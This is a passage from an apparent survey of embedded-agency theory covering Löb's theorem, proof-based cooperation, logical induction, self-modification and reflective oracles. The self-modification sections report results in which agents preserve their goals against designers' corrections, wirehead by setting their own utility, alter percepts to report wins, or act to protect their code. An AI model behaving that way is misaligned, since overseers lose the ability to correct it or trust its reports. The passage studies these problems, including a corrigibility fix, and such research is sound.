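It might seem that PA should be able to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$, since this only means that whatever PA can prove is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. (This also limits how far an agent that relies on proofs can trust its own future reasoning.)

Now let $P$ be the statement "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$".

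1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. The agent finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the five.
2. The agent then receives \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent has not taken the ten.
3. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code, so PA can carry it out and prove $\Box P \to P$.
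4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

(A search of limited length requires a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.) The proof is correct, and $P$ is true. But the agent mistakenly treats "if $A=10$ then $U=0$" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the ten. The statement is true only because the agent takes the five, so further thought doesn't correct the mistake.

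One attempted fix is to let the agent use any proof about the consequences of its actions, starting with the shortest. It then takes the ten, because it's easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But somebody could rewrite the world's code to do the same thing in a way that is hard to analyse. The proof of the bills' values then becomes long, while the misleading proof barely grows, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

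Another approach is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, perhaps because its hardware might fail. This avoids the division by zero that an evidential agent faces when it is sure of its own action. (Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the evidential agent ignores actions with a probability of zero, so if it were certain of taking the five, it would never consider the ten.) But the uncertain agent's beliefs can still be unreasonable. Suppose it nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly, because damaged agents do many things badly, so it keeps turning left.

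A third fix is to have the agent occasionally take an action it did not favour, without being able to predict when. If it faces the problem often enough, it will sometimes take the ten and learn what the ten is worth. This works well for the two bills but can fail when others are watching. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A rare, unpredictable theft might go well because the interviewer can't foresee it. The applicant would then have reason to think stealing is worthwhile, but the interviewer would never hire a person who stole as a matter of policy.

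### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Löb's theorem can also lead agents to a good outcome. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject a partner whose code differed by a single space. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though they seem to be stuck waiting for proofs about each other.

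As Levine explains, two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let $P$ be "both FairBots cooperate". If $P$ has a proof, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so $P$ is true. PA can verify this, so it proves $\Box P \to P$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $P$. If PA proves only true statements about these programs, FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

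The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that search only for proofs up to $k$ characters long. Their version of FairBot, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and two copies cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CupodBot both defect, even though they cooperate by default, because such a proof exists for the same reason as before.

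Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised this theory, including the limits on proof length, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into one of the same length, so the two must act differently. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Some other pairings remain open because one program would have to prove, within its length limit, that the other's search fails, and such a proof can be much longer than the limit.

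These results do not require functional decision theory. A causal agent that had to choose which program to submit could choose DupocBot, since the opponent reads the code and reacts to it. Against another DupocBot, that choice earns 3, and no other program earns more. A causal agent would bind itself before Newcomb's predictor arrives for a similar reason. This reasoning does not establish what a causal agent should do when its twin cannot observe any commitment.

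### Probabilities for unproved statements

A proof search either succeeds or fails, but people often have partial confidence in mathematical statements they can't yet prove. Standard probability theory can't represent this partial confidence because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code and inputs must therefore already know what it will do. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning something like probabilities to statements that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not had time to work out.

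Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction is the best-developed answer. Levine describes it as a market in mathematical statements. On day $n$, each statement $\varphi$ has a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1, and a process of deduction gradually reveals which statements are theorems. The prices must prevent any trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks only a limited amount from making unlimited profits. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of $\pi$ is a 7" at 0.3 for digits that nobody had computed yet. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly selling the statement. The prices therefore have to settle near 0.1, even though each digit is already determined.

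An agent could use such prices while deliberating. To estimate its chance of getting \$10 if it takes the ten, it would divide the price of "I take the ten and get \$10" by the price of "I take the ten". If the second price is above zero, the ratio is defined, and the agent can compare its options without first proving which it will choose. In FairBot's problem, the agent could be 80% confident, before finding any proof, that its opponent will cooperate.

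However, the ratio is not necessarily a sensible counterfactual. If the market becomes almost sure that the agent will take the five, bets about what follows from taking the ten will almost never be settled, so traders gain little by correcting their prices. The agent may have to explore to keep these prices accurate, which brings back the security guard's problem. Even accurate ratios are evidential, meaning that they treat the choice as evidence about everything related to it. An agent that predicts its own actions reasons in the same way. Meulemans and colleagues show that such an agent can cooperate with an identical copy of itself, and they develop this result into a theory of embedded equilibria. Whether logical counterfactuals should work this way is still open.

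### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

Reinforcement learners avoid the question in one sense, because they estimate the value of an action by trying it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) asked what such agents learn when rewards depend on the policy as well as the action. Their practical example is a self-driving car. If it drives carefully on randomly chosen days, careful driving looks good because other drivers treat the car as usual. But they may cut in front of it if they know it always drives carefully.

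Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. A policy $\pi$ is ratifiable if every action it might take is a best action, given that the agent's policy is $\pi$. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and explores enough for its estimates to become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise, its estimates would eventually rank another action higher, and the learner would move away from the policy.

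In the twin dilemma, suppose the twin draws its action independently from the same policy, which cooperates with probability $p$. Cooperating then earns $3p$ on average and defecting earns $1+4p$, so defecting always looks better by $1+p$, just as it does to the causal agent. The only ratifiable policy is to always defect, which earns 1. But the average reward of the whole policy is

$$p \cdot 3p + (1-p)(1+4p) = 1 + 3p - p^2,$$

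which rises to 3 when $p$ is 1. The learner cannot settle on the best policy because it compares actions under its current policy and never compares policies.

This result depends on what the twin responds to. If the twin instead matched each individual action with probability $q$, including exploratory ones, the learner would average a reward of $3q$ for cooperating and $5-4q$ for defecting. Like the evidential agent, it would learn to cooperate whenever $q$ is above 5/7. Bell and colleagues note that if Newcomb's predictor foresees the action itself, an ordinary MDP can represent the problem. They think prediction of the policy is more realistic for AI systems, which can randomise their actions but whose code may reveal the probabilities.

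Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death, who can predict its policy, picks the same one. The best policy is to choose each city with probability one half, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't follow that policy, so its preferred city keeps changing. Learners that randomise more smoothly often do better. In a variant where the best policy goes to one city two thirds of the time, they reliably found that policy in simulations if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem in which such learners provably never converge, although a ratifiable policy exists. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as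 a win adds, simulated learners cycled between the three moves in longer and longer periods.

A learner can avoid the trap by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that evaluates policies by their worst case over a set of hypotheses. This agent chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but the implementation covers only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. The computation needed to evaluate whole policies grows quickly with the number of states. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are over a million deterministic policies but only 40 action values.

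## Would a utility maximiser keep its goal if it could change itself?

An agent that can compare whole policies can also consider replacing its own policy, or the utility function behind it. A program with access to its source code could make either change directly. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to protect its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

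### Three ways to value a change

In their model, every action has two parts, $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$, where $\check a_t$ affects the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the next action. In a variant, the agent chooses its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, and its later self acts optimally for that function. An agent that chooses its current policy or utility function again does not modify itself. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because an agent's estimates can change while its policy, a fixed mapping from histories to actions, stays the same.

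Let $h_k$ be the history up to and including the result of step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Bigr],$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Bigr],$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1},\, \pi_{t+2},\, \ldots}\Bigl[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Bigr].$$

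The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ shows which policies the agent expects will choose its later actions. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two use their current one. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a modification will change what it does.

Suppose that heating carries no penalty and warms the room 80% of the time, waiting leaves it cold, each warm step is worth 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Always heating is worth $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$. The controller could instead heat once and install a utility function that always gives 1. Its later self then has no reason to heat, so suppose it waits.

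| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that installing the constant utility function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. They imagine a chess program that enters its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also enter a command that sets its own utility to 1. A hedonistic program that found this bug would use the command and stop trying to win at chess. In the worst case, it would then act only to survive so that it could keep receiving the perfect score.

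An ignorant agent is indifferent to being modified, so it may damage itself by accident. Agents built on a dualistic model are typically ignorant in this sense, as AIXI is in the anvil problem.

A realistic agent keeps its goal. Suppose a new policy would act badly after some percept, as judged by the agent's original utility function. The agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability, so installing that policy has a lower expected value than keeping the present one. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard had proved earlier that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is true even of ignorant agents, whereas the newer theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

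The realistic chess program would not change its utility function, because its later self would then play worse. It might still alter the chessboard program to report wins, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to its input percepts.

### What goal preservation depends on

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result:

- The agent uses a model to predict the future and judges it by its current utility function.
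- The agent can predict how a modification will affect its later policy.
- The utility function does not itself favour modification.

The proof also requires the agent to be a perfect optimiser. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of misjudging a modification and installing a different goal, which it then protects just as firmly. The original goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies agents with limits of this kind. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes another way to misjudge a modification, which Wang and colleagues identified in 2025. A modification can improve an agent's expected performance while making it worse at learning, for example by enlarging its set of hypotheses until limited feedback can no longer correct the agent.

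Everitt and colleagues also assume that only the agent can modify itself. Ring and Orseau dropped this assumption in their work on the delusion box and let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. They found that under reasonable circumstances, a reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code. The box already gives it full reward at every step, whether or not it does what its designers wanted, so its total depends only on how long it survives intact. The same reasoning suggests that a prediction-seeking agent would protect its code too, whereas a goal-seeking agent that has collected its single payoff would have no further reason to. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved entirely as expected.

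Goal preservation is also a problem when the goal is wrong. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If it learns its values by changing its utility function, it will prefer to stop learning. It may also switch off exploration that lowers its expected utility.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to remove an agent's resistance to updates by changing its goal. Each action comes in a version that rejects updates and a version that accepts them. The new goal gives both versions the value that the action would have if the agent rejected updates, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. If heating is worth 8 with updates rejected, then heating while accepting updates scores $8 + \delta$. The agent takes the same action as before but leaves itself open to correction. The paper extends this to any agents the first agent creates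 by letting it reject updates to them too, which removes its reason to avoid building correctable ones. Deciding which actions count as creating an agent is difficult, and the paper offers only a near-term approximation, which counts actions such as training a neural network on a goal that resists correction.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She therefore never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

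A critic in a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and had to keep that goal to get one. Southan answers that means-end rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have. Southan agrees that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and denies only that abandoning it is a mistake.

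Much of this dispute is about what "having a goal" means. A utility function over trajectories scores the second day as well as the first, so an agent that maximises it will press the button. Another commenter makes the same point by comparing two agents. One maximises $\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)$, so it judges every later state by its present values and protects them. The other maximises $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$, so it judges each state by the values it will have then and would choose values that are easy to satisfy. Southan says that the argument is not about hedonistic agents of this second type. But in Everitt and colleagues' analysis, only the ignorant agent is neutral about changing its goal, and it is neutral because it overlooks the consequences.

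### The Löbian obstacle

A realistic agent has to foresee what its later self will do, but it cannot do so in detail if the later self is more capable. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would play just as well, though a weaker player can still expect the stronger one to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff concluded in 2013 that an agent must base its trust in a successor on the successor's general properties rather than on a forecast of its actions. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

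They studied a parent agent that takes an action only if it can prove in some formal system $T$, such as Peano arithmetic, that the action is safe. The parent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Let $D(b)$ mean "the successor does $b$", let $G(b)$ mean "$b$ is safe", and let $\Box$ mean "$T$ proves that".

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves $D(b) \to \Box G(b)$, since the successor acts only on proof.
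2. To approve the successor, the parent needs $D(b) \to G(b)$ for every action $b$ that the successor might take.
3. The missing step is $\Box G(b) \to G(b)$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

The parent would therefore have to check all of the successor's possible actions itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even though the successor reasons exactly as the parent does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that even before the modification, the agent cannot affirm that its own reasoning is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

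Adding an axiom that the system, including the new axiom, is sound lets the system prove every statement, by Löb's theorem, including that every action is safe. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that an agent with too much power to reason about itself may approve obviously bad modifications, while one with too little cannot approve obviously good ones.

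A parent can avoid the contradiction by using a stronger system than its successor does. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ add to $T_k$ the axiom that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_{10}$ can trust a successor that uses $T_9$. But each generation has a weaker system than the last, and after ten handovers no weaker system is left in the list. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes that the parent should only check that the successor keeps the same rule. This would prevent successors from improving their logic, and although it would guarantee that they look for proofs, it would not establish that what they prove is true.

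### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed how an agent could have almost complete knowledge of its own probabilities. An agent with exact knowledge would contradict itself on the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If its probability were 0.3, it would be certain that the sentence was true, and if it were 0.7, certain that it was false. A probability of exactly 0.5 avoids the contradiction as long as the agent knows it only to within an arbitrarily small error. The framework is not practical to compute. Abram Demski writes in *Seeking collaborators* that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need less suspicious solutions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise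 replaces exact verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps.

A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no reason to change them. Both the goal and the decision rule have to tile, and causal decision theory does not. A causal agent would change its rule before meeting Newcomb's predictor, but its new rule would still handle some problems badly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a blackmailer who studies agents' original source code to decide whom to threaten. Refusing all such threats would deter the blackmailer, but a causal agent regards the choices of other instances of its code as independent of its own, so it sees no benefit in committing to refuse.

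Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, therefore study updateless agents, which choose their whole policy at once. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends only on an agent's outward behaviour. Under this assumption, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one.

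Their main theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses a separate action for each observation. When choosing one action, it knows that the same rule determines its other actions, but not what they will be. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, without remembering the first press, and receives \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red. It would then gain from modifying itself, so the theorem must assume that such failures don't occur. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes the response to just one observation.

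With these and a few other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a modification. The most demanding assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They hope to replace this assumption with something based on logical induction, which can assign prices to statements about the agent's own beliefs. But a logical inductor's early prices are nearly arbitrary, and an updateless agent would keep deferring to them.

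*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up note, allows this estimate to be too low by up to $\varepsilon$. If the other assumptions hold exactly, a modification can then seem better than the best alternative by at most $\varepsilon$. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the note proves that the average advantage of modification shrinks to zero. This is an improvement, but it requires either extra assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to one another or forcing the agent to explore. The agent could also still make occasional large mistakes while the average shrinks to zero, and a single bad modification could be permanent.

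### Testing a successor instead

Developers can also run an automatic check on each proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. In their proof, a program counts as good if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong in both cases. The same kind of replacement also rules out a randomised check that errs at most a third of the time, and a search that must find an improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one.

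A check can still be safe if it rejects some good changes, as the proof-based parent does. It can also be exact if it only measures performance over a limited time on a limited number of proposals. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this limited score and lower the true one. For example, if a test runs a heater controller for 100 steps, each update might add one warm step during the test and remove two afterwards.

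### Systems without an explicit utility function

All of these models specify exactly what the agent is trying to preserve. A commenter on the timing problem objects that this reflects an old expectation that programmers would write an AI system's goal as code. In current systems, a goal is more likely to emerge from a complex network, and there may be no separate utility function to protect.

Southan replies that the claim about goal preservation is meant to cover all rational agents, however they store their goals. Another commenter argues that the storage might not matter, because if a system chooses actions that it expects to bring about some outcome, the same process will count against abandoning that outcome. Everitt and colleagues' model of policy modification also needs no utility function in the code. This is a good reply for systems that predict the effects of changes to themselves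 and choose accordingly, but it does not apply to the heater switch, which predicts nothing.

The reply is also weaker for a system whose goals vary with its situation. Suppose a controller favours warmth in the morning and low bills in the evening. If it could rewrite itself, it might keep only the goal it had at that time of day, deleting its preference for warmth in the evening or for low bills in the morning. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, raises a deeper problem for systems that can also modify how they tell one version of themselves from another, since they then have no fixed standard for what counts as the same agent.

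A system's goals can also change without any decision to change them, for example through further training. The theorems do not cover such changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which alignment-related behaviour shifted over a short series of updates. Nobody yet knows whether the conditions for goal preservation would still hold over a long series of updates in which a language model also revises the process that produces them.

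## What do models that place the agent inside the world look like?

In the models of self-modification, an agent can rewrite its own policy or goal, but its computation happens outside the environment and uses no resources. Only the results enter the environment. Several researchers have tried to remove this remaining dualism. Some focus on the agent as a physical process that the world can interrupt or damage. Others focus on the agent as a reasoner whose beliefs have to cover a world that includes the reasoner itself.

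### Choosing the first program

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent into its environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory sit in the environment, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power runs the code. At each step, the current program proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run, which may be different. The model therefore doesn't need separate actions and observations. An observation is whatever the environment writes into the agent's memory, and an action is whatever the agent writes there for the environment to read.

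An environment that can read an agent's code can discriminate against a particular program. For any program, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other program a reward of 1. So no reinforcement-learning agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in all environments. A dualistic environment could not single out a program this way, because it receives only actions and so must treat two programs that act alike identically.

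In the second stage, the environment also runs the program. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and let $\rho$ give the probability of each possible content after a given past. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$, at most $L$ bits long, that maximises $V(\pi_1)$, where

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

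Here $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step, but this one contains no actions and no later maxima. Somebody chooses $\pi_1$, and from then on the physics of the world determines what the agent does. The limit $L$ is the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow afterwards if the world has room for it.

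The formula automatically accounts for the side effects of computation. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a game devised by Nate Soares in which a box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or get all ten by solving a very demanding computational problem. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. If $\rho$ describes the processor and the thermometer correctly, a program that works on the problem at full speed is worth nothing, and a program that takes one prize is worth one. A program that works slowly enough to stay cool might be worth ten. The model needs no separate limit on computing time, because the world determines how much computation the agent gets.

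Orseau and Ring also imagine an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. The initial program is a square of cells containing a pattern called the heart, and utility is 1 while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside the square and destroy it. The best initial square may therefore contain machinery that detects and avoids gliders, although the utility function need not appear in the square. Orseau and Ring also allow $\pi_t$ to include the entire grid after the first step, so the goal can cover more than the agent. For example, utility could be the number of live cells in the whole grid.

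$\rho$ represents the uncertainty of whoever picks the program. In *Embedded World-Models*, part of their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who thinks about the world from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Emmy cannot reason from outside the world. Orseau and Ring come close to conceding this when they say that only the processes that write the initial program exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. But if the programmers are part of the environment, the formula does not describe how they should reason either.

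The objection is good if the aim is a theory of reasoning, but the formula is still a better standard for judging finished designs than Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which fixes the agent's hardware in advance and keeps it outside the environment. The standard is hard to apply because there are more than $10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits, and if $\rho$ covers every computable world, no algorithm can calculate the exact value of even one of them. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

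### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Predicting an equally powerful agent is difficult even with unlimited computing time. If two agents each simulate the other to find out what it will do, neither simulation ends. The modeller also can't simply add each agent's policy to the other's list of hypotheses, because once the first agent considers a new policy for the second, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then consider that new policy, which may change its own, and so on. For both agents to have a "grain of truth", meaning that each one's hypotheses include the other's actual policy, the set of hypotheses must already contain agents that reason with that same set.

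Computer scientists study such problems with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle only moves the problem up a level. A machine with an oracle for whether ordinary programs halt can determine this for all of them, but not for machines with the same oracle. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this hierarchy in 2015 with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. The questions have the form "is the probability that this machine prints 1 greater than $p$?"

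Such an oracle can avoid contradiction by randomizing its answers. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 0.8, and prints 1 if and only if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be false, because always answering yes would make the probability 0 and always answering no would make it 1. The oracle instead answers no 80% of the time, so the machine prints 1 with a probability of exactly 0.8. The oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold.

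The same device removes the contradiction in rock-paper-scissors. If both players ask the oracle which move will do best against the other, the oracle's only stable answers lead each player to choose each move with probability 1/3. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own policy.

Fallenstein and colleagues used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing other such agents. Surprisingly, this agent is easier to compute than AIXI, because it can randomise between tied actions instead of having to detect exact ties. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach underrated for this reason. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program could approximate the agent's behaviour ever more closely, though there would be no way to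 tell how close it was. But the agent itself still needs unlimited processing power, and MIRI points out that it knows all the consequences of its own beliefs, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

### Beliefs about universes

In the original reflective AIXI, the agent's own policy is still no part of what it is uncertain about. Meulemans and colleagues replace hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so it describes the agent along with everything else. After a history $h$, the agent updates its weight on each universe twice, on its own action $a$ and then on the percept $e$:

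$$w(\lambda \mid ha) \propto w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h), \qquad w(\lambda \mid hae) \propto w(\lambda \mid ha)\,\lambda(e \mid ha).$$

Joint AIXI also treats its actions as evidence, but no hypothesis in its prior describes its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a set of universes that includes every computable universe and those that contain their agents. The prior then has a grain of truth, and the agent's predictions about itself and everyone else converge to the true probabilities, even though the other agents keep learning, because a universe in the set can include their learning. The agent picks the action that, treated as evidence, gives the highest expected discounted reward, as in evidential decision theory.

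Updating on actions matters when agents resemble each other. Suppose two agents each run one of 16 equally likely policies, and the first thinks there is a one-half chance that the second is its copy. It then gives a universe in which both run one particular policy a prior probability of $\frac12 \times \frac1{16} + \frac12 \times \frac1{256} \approx 0.033$. If its beliefs about the two policies were independent, that probability would be 1/256. The agent's total prediction loss is at most the negative base-2 logarithm of the true universe's prior probability, so the copy hypothesis lowers the limit from 8 bits to 4.9 if both agents run that policy. If they run different policies, it raises the limit from 8 bits to 9. The actual losses may differ by less than these limits do.

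Meulemans and colleagues show how such beliefs can lead to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. The two agents are identical, but neither knows this. With these payoffs, an agent should cooperate once it is more than 50% sure that the other is a copy.

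Suppose each agent starts out 10% sure that the other is a copy of itself, and that, of the policies it considers, 5% always defect against a defector and half of the rest stop defecting at each round. Copies always match, but unrelated policies match only some of the time, so each round in which both defect raises the probability that the other is a copy, from 10% to 17%, 28%, 40% and then 50.4%. After these four rounds, both agents cooperate, and they keep cooperating forever. If they had started out less than about 4.8% sure, they would never have cooperated, because unrelated agents that always defect would have remained too likely an explanation for the defections.

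The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the prior probability of two agents being copies should be high because that is the simpler hypothesis: a universe with two copies of one agent takes about half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior based on program length always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its surroundings. This gives a better basis for expecting copies to cooperate than assuming that they will, but the support is weaker when two agents share only part of their design.

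### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs about universes, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games if the agents' priors have a grain of truth. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents must also agree about what would happen if one of them did something it never does.

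That last condition matters most. Suppose two agents are certain to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Defection then has probability 0, so the probability that the twin defects given that the agent defects is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues give a small probability $\varepsilon$ to both agents defecting and $1-\varepsilon$ to both cooperating, then let $\varepsilon$ shrink towards 0. For every positive $\varepsilon$, an agent that defects is certain that its twin defects too. With the payoffs of the repeated game above, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium. But if the small probability went to one agent defecting alone, a defector would expect to earn 3, and cooperation would no longer be stable.

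Whether cooperation is an equilibrium thus depends on the probabilities of events that never occur. Meulemans and colleagues set these probabilities using known facts, such as a shared design or genetic kinship. This is reasonable for exact copies, but for agents that are merely similar, the modeler must still specify how closely their choices would be correlated. This is much the same difficulty as drawing the graph in functional decision theory.

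The new equilibria are also much less distinctive outside repeated games with known rules. An agent that has to learn how its environment works can reach the same cooperation without beliefs about itself, by supposing that its choice causes the other agent to make the same one. This supposition is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded and dualistic agents have the same subjective equilibria in this general setting.

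They also prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, two controllers could leave a room freezing for ever if each had a dogmatic prior against heating, of the kind AIXI can have. A grain of truth guarantees good predictions about what the agents do, but not about what they never try. The equilibrium concept therefore puts almost no limit on behaviour unless an argument rules out such priors or the agents explore enough to correct them.

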